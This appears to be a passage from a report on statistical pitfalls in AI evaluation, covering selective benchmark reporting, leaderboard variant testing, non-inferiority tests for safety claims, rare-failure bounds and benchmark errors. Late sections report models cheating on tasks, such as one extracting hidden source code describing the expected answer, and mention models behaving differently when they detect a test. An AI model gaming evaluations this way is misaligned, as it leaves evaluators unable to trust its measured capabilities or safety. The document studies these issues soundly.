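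Selective reporting of benchmarks is harder to detect. A developer who runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the eight most favourable scores misleads readers, even though each score is accurate. Readers cannot apply Bonferroni or any other correction because they don't know that the developer ran 20. They would know if the developer listed every benchmark run, including those without a published score. An analysis plan of the kind the Census Bureau requires would show which benchmarks the developer had meant to report.

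Even when every developer reports honestly, records favour lucky models. Suppose that 50 equally good models are released one after another. The k-th model has a 1/k chance of scoring higher than all its predecessors, so on average about 3.5 of the 49 later models will set a new record by luck alone. The record holder's score is also probably too high, which makes it harder for a slightly better successor to beat it.

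### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined selection on Chatbot Arena using records of 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. The researchers found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names and did not have to publish the scores. They identified 27 such variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

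*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test in which two identical copies of one Cohere model were submitted to LMArena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. They were right, since a gap between identical models could hardly be anything else. But a company that can publish the higher score benefits from the noise. These intervals imply standard errors of about 11 points, so choosing the better of two identical copies raises the published score by about 6 points on average.

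The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing more variants raised the best score, but their paper gives conflicting figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrarily chosen variance, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

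Messing's calculations support the smaller figure for a model with a typical number of votes. In a sample with a median of 163 votes per model, he found that choosing the best of 27 variants would add 45 points by luck. He projected a gain of 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch. The maximum of 27 standard normal draws averages about 2, so these gains imply standard errors of about 22 and 5 points.

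Ten points is a small difference in quality, since it means users would prefer the model about 51% of the time, but it can change a ranking considerably. On the leaderboard of 18 November 2026, ten extra points would have moved the model in 23rd place, with a score of 1,500, to 12th.

LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new users vote. If the earlier votes still count, it disappears gradually. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 points after 6,000 and to about 1 point after 30,000. The excess is therefore largest at launch, when developers announce their rankings.

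In an early reply on social media, LMArena's operators said they published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected on his weblog that this left out the main point, because a company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. LMArena's longer response defended the practice by arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. A benchmark can do this, as the formula above shows, but the score used to pick the winner should not also be used to estimate its quality.

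LMArena denied that it had favoured large companies, saying that any company could test variants if there was capacity and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In September 2025, LMArena (2025) stated that all companies may test several variants, and it began marking the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's (2026) policy, updated in April, requires companies to confirm in writing that the model tested is identical to the one they intend to release. These rules reduce the bias after launch and prevent companies from substituting a different model for the one tested, but the 2025 policy still allowed private sharing of unreleased models' results.

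Singh and colleagues also raised a concern about training data, estimating that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. In their experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so little can be inferred from the gain about how people would vote. The experiment does show that a model can improve on one kind of prompt by training on it, which would be a real gain in the score but weak evidence of general ability.

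### What leaderboard and index intervals leave out

Arena's intervals mainly reflect which prompts and votes it happened to collect. They do not account for a company's choice among variants, and they treat the mixture of prompts as given. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats. The prompts in these battles were longer, harder and more often about programming. The votes also favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had given the preceding answers. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for both biases, and told readers to expect slight shifts in scores.

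First place can also depend on very few votes. Messing cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that dropping 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, or 3 in every 100,000, could change the top model. An analyst has to choose which votes to drop, because losing the same number at random would rarely matter. The result therefore shows how narrow the lead was and how much a few unusual votes could influence it, more than it estimates ordinary sampling error.

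Developers can exploit a leaderboard more when a language model replaces human voters. Messing projected that the best of 27 variants, at 3,464 votes per model, would gain 41 points if one model grader with one prompt did all the judging, compared with 10 points with human voters. Collecting more battles does not remove the grader's quirks, but averaging over three graders and five prompts reduced the projected gain to 7 points.

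Composite indices combine several benchmarks into one score, which turns many comparisons into a single one. If an index is a plain average of k benchmarks with independent errors, its standard error is:

$$SE_{\text{index}} = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 + \dots + SE_k^2}$$

The smallest benchmark can account for most of this sum. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 89 tasks and 80% on another of 12,032 questions, the standard errors are 4.2 and 0.4 points. The average of the two scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the small benchmark accounts for 99% of the variance. If an index weights the two benchmarks equally, each of the 89 tasks counts as much as 135 of the questions.

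An interval based on this formula also treats the choice of benchmarks and weights as fixed. Suppose that Larch 2 scores 81% in programming and 70% in science, and Alder scores 79% and 73%. Alder leads by half a point if both subjects count equally, but Larch 2 leads by a third of a point if programming counts double. Testing more items would make both leads more certain, but it wouldn't show which weights are right.

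Changes to the definition of a component have the same effect. Arena ranks agents partly by "steerability", which until September 2026 measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge, and in October it made a similar change to its score for errors at the command line. It reported that many models had shifted. No interval around the old scores could have indicated this, because the new scores measure something different.

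### When to correct for multiple comparisons

Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce the chance of detecting real differences. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points on 500 items falls from 39% to about 9%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,700 items per benchmark, compared with 1,400 for a single test.

Critics of corrections also point out that most readers want to know about one pair of models. If a customer is choosing between Larch 2 and Alder for programming, that comparison does not become less certain because the developer also tested Fir on chemistry. This objection is right when the reader chose the comparison beforehand, and in that case it is best to publish an ordinary interval for the difference.

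A comparison needs a correction for multiple testing when people choose it because of its result. If a customer scans 150 comparisons and stops at the largest lead, or a developer puts that lead in a headline, the choice favours lucky results. The correction should cover all the comparisons from which the person chose, including any that the developer left out of the published table.

Which correction for multiple comparisons to use depends on how the claim is worded. "Larch 2 improved on at least one of 20 benchmarks" needs a Bonferroni or Holm correction, because a single false positive could make it wrong. For a long list of improvements, where one or two mistakes would do little harm, controlling the false discovery rate detects more of the real improvements. A developer can also avoid the need for a correction by naming one main benchmark in advance and presenting the rest as exploratory.

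Safety tests need different treatment, because correcting for multiple comparisons makes it easier to dismiss a decline. Suppose a new model refuses fewer harmful requests than its predecessor in one of 20 categories, with a p-value of 0.01. After a Bonferroni correction the decline is not significant, but ignoring it could mean releasing a less safe model. The developer should report the uncorrected result, say that it was one of 20, and test that category again with new requests. The second test needs no correction because it is a single planned comparison.

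## Claims of no difference, of staying below a threshold, and of rare failure

Developers often claim that a new model is no less safe than its predecessor, or that it scores below the level that calls for extra safeguards. The usual significance test is unsuited to such claims because it presumes that the models are equally safe, so a developer with a small test set will rarely have to report a decline. A suitable test assumes that the new model is worse, or over the threshold, and requires evidence to reject that assumption.

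*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, counted 6 safety failures in 72 cases under the policy it was testing and 1 in 72 with the unmodified model. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts from independent groups, gave a p-value of 0.116, and a correction for several safety comparisons raised it to 0.579. These p-values don't show that the policy is as safe as the unmodified model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 points, so the policy could be causing as many as one extra failure in every six or seven cases. *PresenceBench* presents the imbalance as a hypothesis for further testing.

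### The Census Bureau's rule on equality

The Census Bureau's ban on stating that two population quantities are equal applies even when the estimates are identical. In one example, two states have the same estimated poverty rate, 8.1%, with the same margin of error, and a writer may still say only that the estimates are "not statistically different". The sentence "The poverty rate remained statistically unchanged" breaks the rule because it refers to the true rate. Adding "estimated" before "poverty rate" makes it acceptable, with the usual footnote about non-significant changes.

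This rule prevents overstatement, but it doesn't require anyone to check for harm. If the standard error of a difference is 1.8 points, a developer could call a 2.9-point fall in the refusal rate "not statistically different" at the Bureau's 10% level. That would be accurate but of little use to someone deciding whether to release the model.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test needs a margin m, the largest difference that would still count as no difference in practice. The analyst then tests whether the true difference is above −m and, separately, whether it is below +m, each at the 5% level. Both tests must succeed. In terms of the observed difference d, the conditions are:

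$$d - 1.645\,SE > -m \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,SE < m$$

Passing both one-sided tests means that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. A non-inferiority test uses only the condition that rules out the new model being worse by more than the margin. "No worse than its predecessor" is a non-inferiority claim, since it allows the new model to be much safer.

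Suppose that in a paired comparison on 500 harmful requests, Larch 2's refusal rate is 0.4 percentage points lower than Larch 1's, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The margin is 2 points. The p-value for a difference is 0.82, and the 90% interval runs from −3.4 to 2.6 points. The interval includes zero, so the developer has not shown a decline. It also extends beyond the margin on both sides, so the developer has not shown equivalence or non-inferiority.

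No result from this test could have shown equivalence, because the interval is 5.9 points wide and the margins are only 4 points apart. If the models' results differ on 16% of requests, as in the earlier examples, the developer would need about 2,500 requests for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, and about 3,400 for equivalence. Both figures assume that the models are equally safe. If Larch 2 were 1 point worse, which is still within the margin, showing non-inferiority would take about 9,900 requests.

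*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes tables of such sample sizes for models compressed to run more cheaply. For a typical compressed model on MMLU, the table gives 2,164 items at a margin of 2 points. The formula behind it gives 80% power for a non-inferiority test but only about 60% for an equivalence test, because an equivalence test can fail on either side. An equivalence test would need about 3,000 items to reach 80% power.

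With enough data, a difference can be significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four of 12 models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, within the margin of 10. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, the parts of a harness that organise a model's work into steps. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which was significant but within the preregistered margin of 2 points.

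Averages can also conceal large changes in opposite directions, so an equivalence result for an average across models is weak evidence about any one of them. The third scaffold lowered the average by 7.3 points. On a test of whether models flatter users, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras therefore recommends testing each configuration separately.

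Two models can have the same score but get different items right. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different items right. Two models that each refuse 96% of harmful requests may likewise comply with different ones, so a developer claiming that a model's safety is unchanged should also report how many individual results changed.

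### Who should set the margin, and when

Developers rarely state a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original, and none gave a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". He concluded that readers had no standard to check the claims against, not that any of them was false.

An analyst should fix the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to cover almost any difference. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points beforehand. One of its systems was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only at a margin of 7 points, so the paper describes the result as "near-parity" and not as a match. If the margin had not already been set, 7 points might have seemed reasonable. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a 7-point margin at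 a reviewer's suggestion after its main results were known, and therefore labelled the analysis exploratory.

The margin also needs a justification. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends a practical criterion, such as a service agreement or a known noise level, over a round number. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tested whether one mechanism explained a system's improvement, and used the system's claimed overall gain of 2.8 points as the margin. The test ruled out a contribution that large from the mechanism. On one medical benchmark, however, the claimed gain was only 0.3 points, and the interval did not rule out a contribution of that size.

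For safety claims, the developer benefits from a wide margin, so someone else should set it where possible, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator. A developer that sets the margin itself should publish it before testing and express it as a change in the failure rate. If the previous model refused 97% of harmful requests, a margin of 2 points would let the share that the model answers rise from 3% to 5%, an increase of two thirds. If each model only has to be within 2 points of its predecessor, the refusal rate could fall by 10 points over five releases without any model failing the test. Comparing every new model with one fixed reference model prevents this.

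A developer can also report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. The developer of Larch 2 could write, with 95% confidence, that Larch 2's refusal rate is at most 3.4 points lower than Larch 1's. Readers could then apply their own margins. A release decision would still need a margin fixed beforehand.

### Scores near a threshold

In a threshold claim, the only sampling error comes from the model's own results. Suppose that a developer's policy requires extra safeguards if a model can solve 25% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and that the developer tests it on 50 independent tasks. Larch 2 solves eight, or 16%. The exact 95% upper limit is 27%, so the developer has not shown that the model is below the threshold. With exact one-sided tests at the 5% level, the possible results divide as follows:

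| Tasks solved out of 50 | What the developer can say |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The true rate is below 25%. |
| 8 to 18 | The test does not show whether the true rate is above or below 25%. |
| 19 to 50 | The true rate is above 25%. |

The middle row covers observed scores from 16% to 36%, so the policy has to specify whether those scores require safeguards. If it requires safeguards only once the developer has shown that a model exceeds the threshold, even a model that solves 18 tasks needs none. If it requires them unless the developer has ruled out that the model exceeds the threshold, even a model that solves eight needs them. The two policies could use the same threshold and test, and readers of a system card with only the sentence "the model did not reach the threshold" would not know which policy applied.

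### No failures in 300 attempts

The invented launch announcement said that testers never got Larch 2 to reveal private data in 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 attempts, the limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied these formulas to eight safety test suites, including AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts. The largest suite had 2,100 items.

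| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper limit for the failure rate | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass the 300-attempt test 97% of the time. Over a million similar conversations, it would fail about 100 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) argues more generally that risk grows with the scale of deployment, which is usually far larger than that of any test.

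A test that finds no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to avoid a security flaw when writing code. In 2,000 attempts, the model typically produced no failures either before or after the training, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had. They propose altering the model's output probabilities until failures are common, measuring the failure rate of the altered model and extrapolating back to the unaltered one. Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method needs full output probabilities from the model before and after training, which outsiders can get only for open models, and it depends on the extrapolation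 being sound.

### Related prompts and determined users

The limit of 1% assumes 300 independent attempts. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and worded each in ten ways, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 300 attempts give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.9%. Kaur calls this method rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from scenario to scenario. That model gives a limit of about 1.4% for this example. If all ten wordings always had the same result, the 300 attempts would give only as much information as 30, and the limit would be 9.5%.

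A developer cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so the test cannot show which of these figures is right. The developer has to take the correlation from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

Even a correct limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. Users who want a model to fail will try many wordings and keep the ones that work. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, a user who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that unsafe outputs with a probability of about one in a million can be missed in ordinary testing but emerge under repeated sampling. There may also be a wording that works every time but resembles none of the attempts in the test. In that case the limit does not show what a determined user can achieve.

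Evaluators can also search for failures. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages are not independent. How much an unsuccessful campaign lowers the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against models known to be unsafe and against acceptable ones. If those rates are 90% and 10%, it divides the odds by 9, but if they are 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5. Measuring the first rate requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and the result may not apply to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

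### Ten attempts at a cyber range

Some tests are too expensive to run hundreds of times. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results from a cyber range, a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

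Three completions in ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete this range, but not that the newer checkpoint completes it more often. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated with a method suited to small samples, runs from −12 to 60 points, so the completion rate may have risen substantially or fallen slightly.

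The AI Security Institute wrote that the newer checkpoint "delivered stronger cyber results", which is accurate as a description. The Institute also had evidence from a second range, which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had not completed. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, that comparison alone gives a p-value of 0.21. The Institute also reports the average number of steps completed, which uses more of the data than a count of complete successes.

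The earlier checkpoint's failure on the second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, shows the danger of reading too much into zero successes. The AI Security Institute warned in April that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. The newer checkpoint of the same model completed the range within weeks. Ten failed attempts would in any case have left a success rate of up to 26% plausible.

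Press coverage was less careful about claims of equality. The Decoder's headline was *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In the Institute's May figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint. But the 95% interval for the difference in their success rates is −36 to 36 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics have cited GPT-5.5's parity on various cyber benchmarks to argue that people should worry less about Mythos. Ten attempts per model on this range provide almost no additional support for that argument.

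### A biology trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The difference was not significant (one-sided p = 0.759).

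The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were around 6%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

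The result is more informative when expressed as a difference in success rates, which was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to 7 points. This interval rules out the 22-point rise that the trial was designed to detect, but not a doubling of the success rate, which the planned rates also implied. Treating the trial as reassuring therefore requires specifying whether the margin is a number of points or a ratio, a choice that matters most when success is rare.

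Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered, but write in their summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. The main result supports this claim only if a 2.6-fold increase would not be substantial. In a separate analysis, planned after seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold increase for a typical one, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but does not rule out a large one. The trial also provides little evidence about the more capable models released since.

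### False alarms and false reassurance

Reversing the test changes which mistake the developer controls. In an ordinary test, the 5% level limits false alarms. In a non-inferiority test, it limits false reassurance. The table shows how often a new model would pass, assuming a standard error of 1.8 points with 500 requests and 0.8 with 2,500:

| Rule for passing | Requests | An equally safe model passes | A model that refuses 3 points less passes |
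|---|---|---|---|
| No significant decline | 500 | 98% | 61% |
| Non-inferior, margin of 2 points | 500 | 30% | 1% |
| No significant decline | 2,500 | 98% | 4% |
| Non-inferior, margin of 2 points | 2,500 | 80% | under 1% |

With 500 requests, the worse model passes under the ordinary rule more than half the time. It almost always fails the non-inferiority test, but so do seven in ten models that are just as safe as their predecessors. Developers may reasonably object to that many false alarms. A larger test set would reduce them without allowing more harm. A wider margin would also reduce them, but only by letting less safe models pass.

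Kaur turns the two costs into a sample size. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 in 100. Suppose that the odds are even before testing, and that an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%. A test with no failures changes the odds by this factor:

$$\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^n$$

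For 300 attempts the factor is 0.22, which leaves odds of about 1 in 4.5. Reaching 1 in 100 takes 915 attempts. If the two failure rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204, and if they are 100 times lower, 92,097. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest and most catastrophic failures, because no affordable set of fixed prompts would be large enough. People will disagree about the cost ratio and the starting odds, but choosing a sample size involves a judgement about both, even if the developer doesn't state it.

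### How developers and evaluators word their findings

Published findings often leave out what readers need for these calculations. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports one kind of misconduct in 0.0% of samples and no attempts by the model to get around an automatic review. Readers need the number of independent samples to calculate an upper limit from these results. The 0.0% figure also may not mean zero cases, since 4 cases in 10,000 would round to 0.0%. The Census Bureau uses "Z" in its tables to mark estimates that round to zero.

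Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how closely the trials were related. She also looked at several safety programmes, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. These programmes dealt more directly with whether good results carry over to new kinds of attack than with whether the samples were large enough.

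The AI Security Institute's April report is a better example of how to word such claims. It said that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and that the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Successful attacks can establish the first claim because it states only a minimum. The second claim does not treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

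The developer of Larch 2 could be equally precise about private data: "Larch 2 did not reveal a user's private data in any of 300 attempts based on 30 scenarios. Allowing for similarity between attempts within a scenario, we estimate with 95% confidence that it would reveal such data in fewer than 2% of similar attempts. We have not tested how it responds to users who keep trying new ways to obtain the data."

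## Errors that a larger test set does not reduce

The limit of 2% for Larch 2's leaks of private data assumes that the testers noticed every leak. If they missed half, making ten times as many attempts would only give a more precise estimate of the rate of noticed leaks. Significance tests have the same weakness, because they allow only for sampling error.

### Four kinds of nonsampling error

The Census Bureau's Standard D3 divides nonsampling error into four kinds. Coverage error occurs when the list behind a survey omits households that belong on it or includes some twice. Nonresponse means data are missing because a household never replied or skipped a question. Processing errors occur in steps such as data entry and coding. Measurement errors come from the questions, the interviewers and the respondents' behaviour.

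Staff must plan indicators of these errors, calculate them, and use them to improve the survey. If fewer than 80% of households respond, staff must also study whether the households that didn't respond differ from those that did. For key questions the threshold is 70%.

These indicators do not measure the bias itself. In an example from Moore and colleagues, a survey had a nonresponse rate of 8.03% in its main part and a further 8.50% in a supplement, or 15.85% in total. The effect on the results depends on how the missing people would have answered, which nobody knows.

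| Kind of error | In a survey | In a benchmark | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Households missing from the list or listed twice | Items that miss the skill claimed, or that the model saw in training | A comparison of the items with real uses; results of checks for memorised items |
| Nonresponse | Households that don't reply | Dropped tasks, refusals, timeouts and crashed runs | The number of each, and how the score treats them |
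| Processing | Mistakes in data entry and coding | Wrong answer keys and faulty tests | The error rate in a random sample of re-marked items |
| Measurement | Effects of wording and interviewers | Effects of prompt, harness and effort setting; models that behave differently when they detect a test | Scores on the same items under different settings |

The Bureau wrote these categories for surveys, and the last two columns are this report's analogy. Some errors could fit in more than one row. An answer memorised in training counts here as a coverage error, because the item no longer belongs to the population of unseen problems. An answer that the model looks up during the test counts as a measurement error, because the harness made it possible.

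The Bureau also warns that response rates are generally inappropriate for samples not drawn at random, and most benchmarks are samples of this kind. A developer can still report the share of a fixed list of items that a model completed, but a high share doesn't show that the list is representative.

### Items that miss the skill or leak into training

SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, test models on fixing bugs or adding features in real software projects. A solution counts if it passes a set of tests, but the projects' maintainers may want more than that. A March 2026 note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, where "PRs" are proposed changes to a project's code. Counting such solutions as successes is a problem for claims about software engineering, though not for claims about passing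 tests. It favours one model over another only if their passing solutions differ in quality, which pass rates cannot show.

The mixture of easy and hard items matters too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 93.2%, but on the 51 tasks in the "Hard" split, Sonnet 5 scored 88.2% and Gemini 58.8%. (The two models also ran in different harnesses.) Adding thousands of tasks in the same mixture would not make the overall score representative for a company whose own problems are mostly hard.

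Leaked items are harder to detect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns per task trying to draw memorised details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human-written fix or parts of the task description word for word. This shows that all three had seen some of the benchmark in training, but not how many points each gained from it.

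GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is the best clue to the size of the gain from memory. One of them required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, although the model may have solved some of them by guessing well. A model with equal skill but a worse memory of these projects would have scored lower.

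Privately written items are safer, but somebody still has access to them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. That is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them. But if it had, the error would favour only OpenAI's models, so it would matter more in a comparison between companies than in a comparison between two of OpenAI's models.

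### Missing results

When a model refuses, crashes or runs out of time, the evaluator can count the item as wrong, leave it out or try again. Epoch AI tells models in advance that a missing answer scores zero on FrontierMath. This is a sensible rule if the claim is about getting answers. If the evaluator leaves out a share m of the items instead, the score changes by:

$$\bar{y}_{\text{completed}} - \bar{y}_{\text{all}} = m\,(\bar{y}_{\text{completed}} - \bar{y}_{\text{missing}})$$

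Suppose a model times out on 5% of items, scores 80% on the rest, and would have scored 40% on the timed-out items with more time. Leaving those items out raises its score by 2 points (5% of the 40-point difference), no matter how many items the test has.

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex 5.2 write 20 scripts for a data analysis competition that teams of statisticians had entered in 2016. Three scripts failed to run, and the researchers left them out of the results. Eight of the other 17 performed reasonably well, which is 47% of the scripts that ran but 40% of all the scripts the model wrote. Leaving out the failures made the model look better, so counting them would strengthen the researchers' conclusion that the human experts did better.

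A completion rate of 85% would not have triggered a bias study under Standard D3. The Bureau's threshold seems too lenient for benchmarks, where developers announce leads of two or three points. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, a completion rate of 95.4%. A model that solved 382 of those 477 would score 80.1%. Across all 500 tasks, it could have solved between 382 and 405, for a score of 76.4% to 81.0%. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 from Claude 4 onwards. The omissions do no harm when OpenAI compares two of its models on the same 477 tasks, but they can favour either side when a reader compares an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic.

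Standard D3 also requires separate rates for each type of nonresponse in household surveys, such as refusals and failures to find the address. Developers could likewise report refusals, timeouts and crashes separately, because each means something different to users. In *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*, Compagna (2026) attributes that combination's low scores on a security benchmark to timeouts and more frequent cheating. Cursor, a coding tool, usually outperformed Anthropic's own tool in these tests when both used the same model. A time limit penalises slow combinations of model and tool, which is fair when testing a claim about finishing work on time but misleading when testing a claim about what the model can do.

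Cheating creates the same choice. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

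| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking depends on the rule for scoring its cheating attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both. Excluding the cheating attempts is a middle option, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

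Counting cheating as failure is right for estimating how often a user would get honest work. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

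### Faulty tests and answer keys

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The other 7 had various faults.

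The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, and it chose tasks that a model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so at least that share is faulty. The audit also finds mainly one kind of error, because a test that accepts bad solutions produces passes, which an audit of failures tends to miss.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a broader audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After further checks, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict. Others accepted incomplete solutions, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its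 recommendation of the benchmark after the audit.

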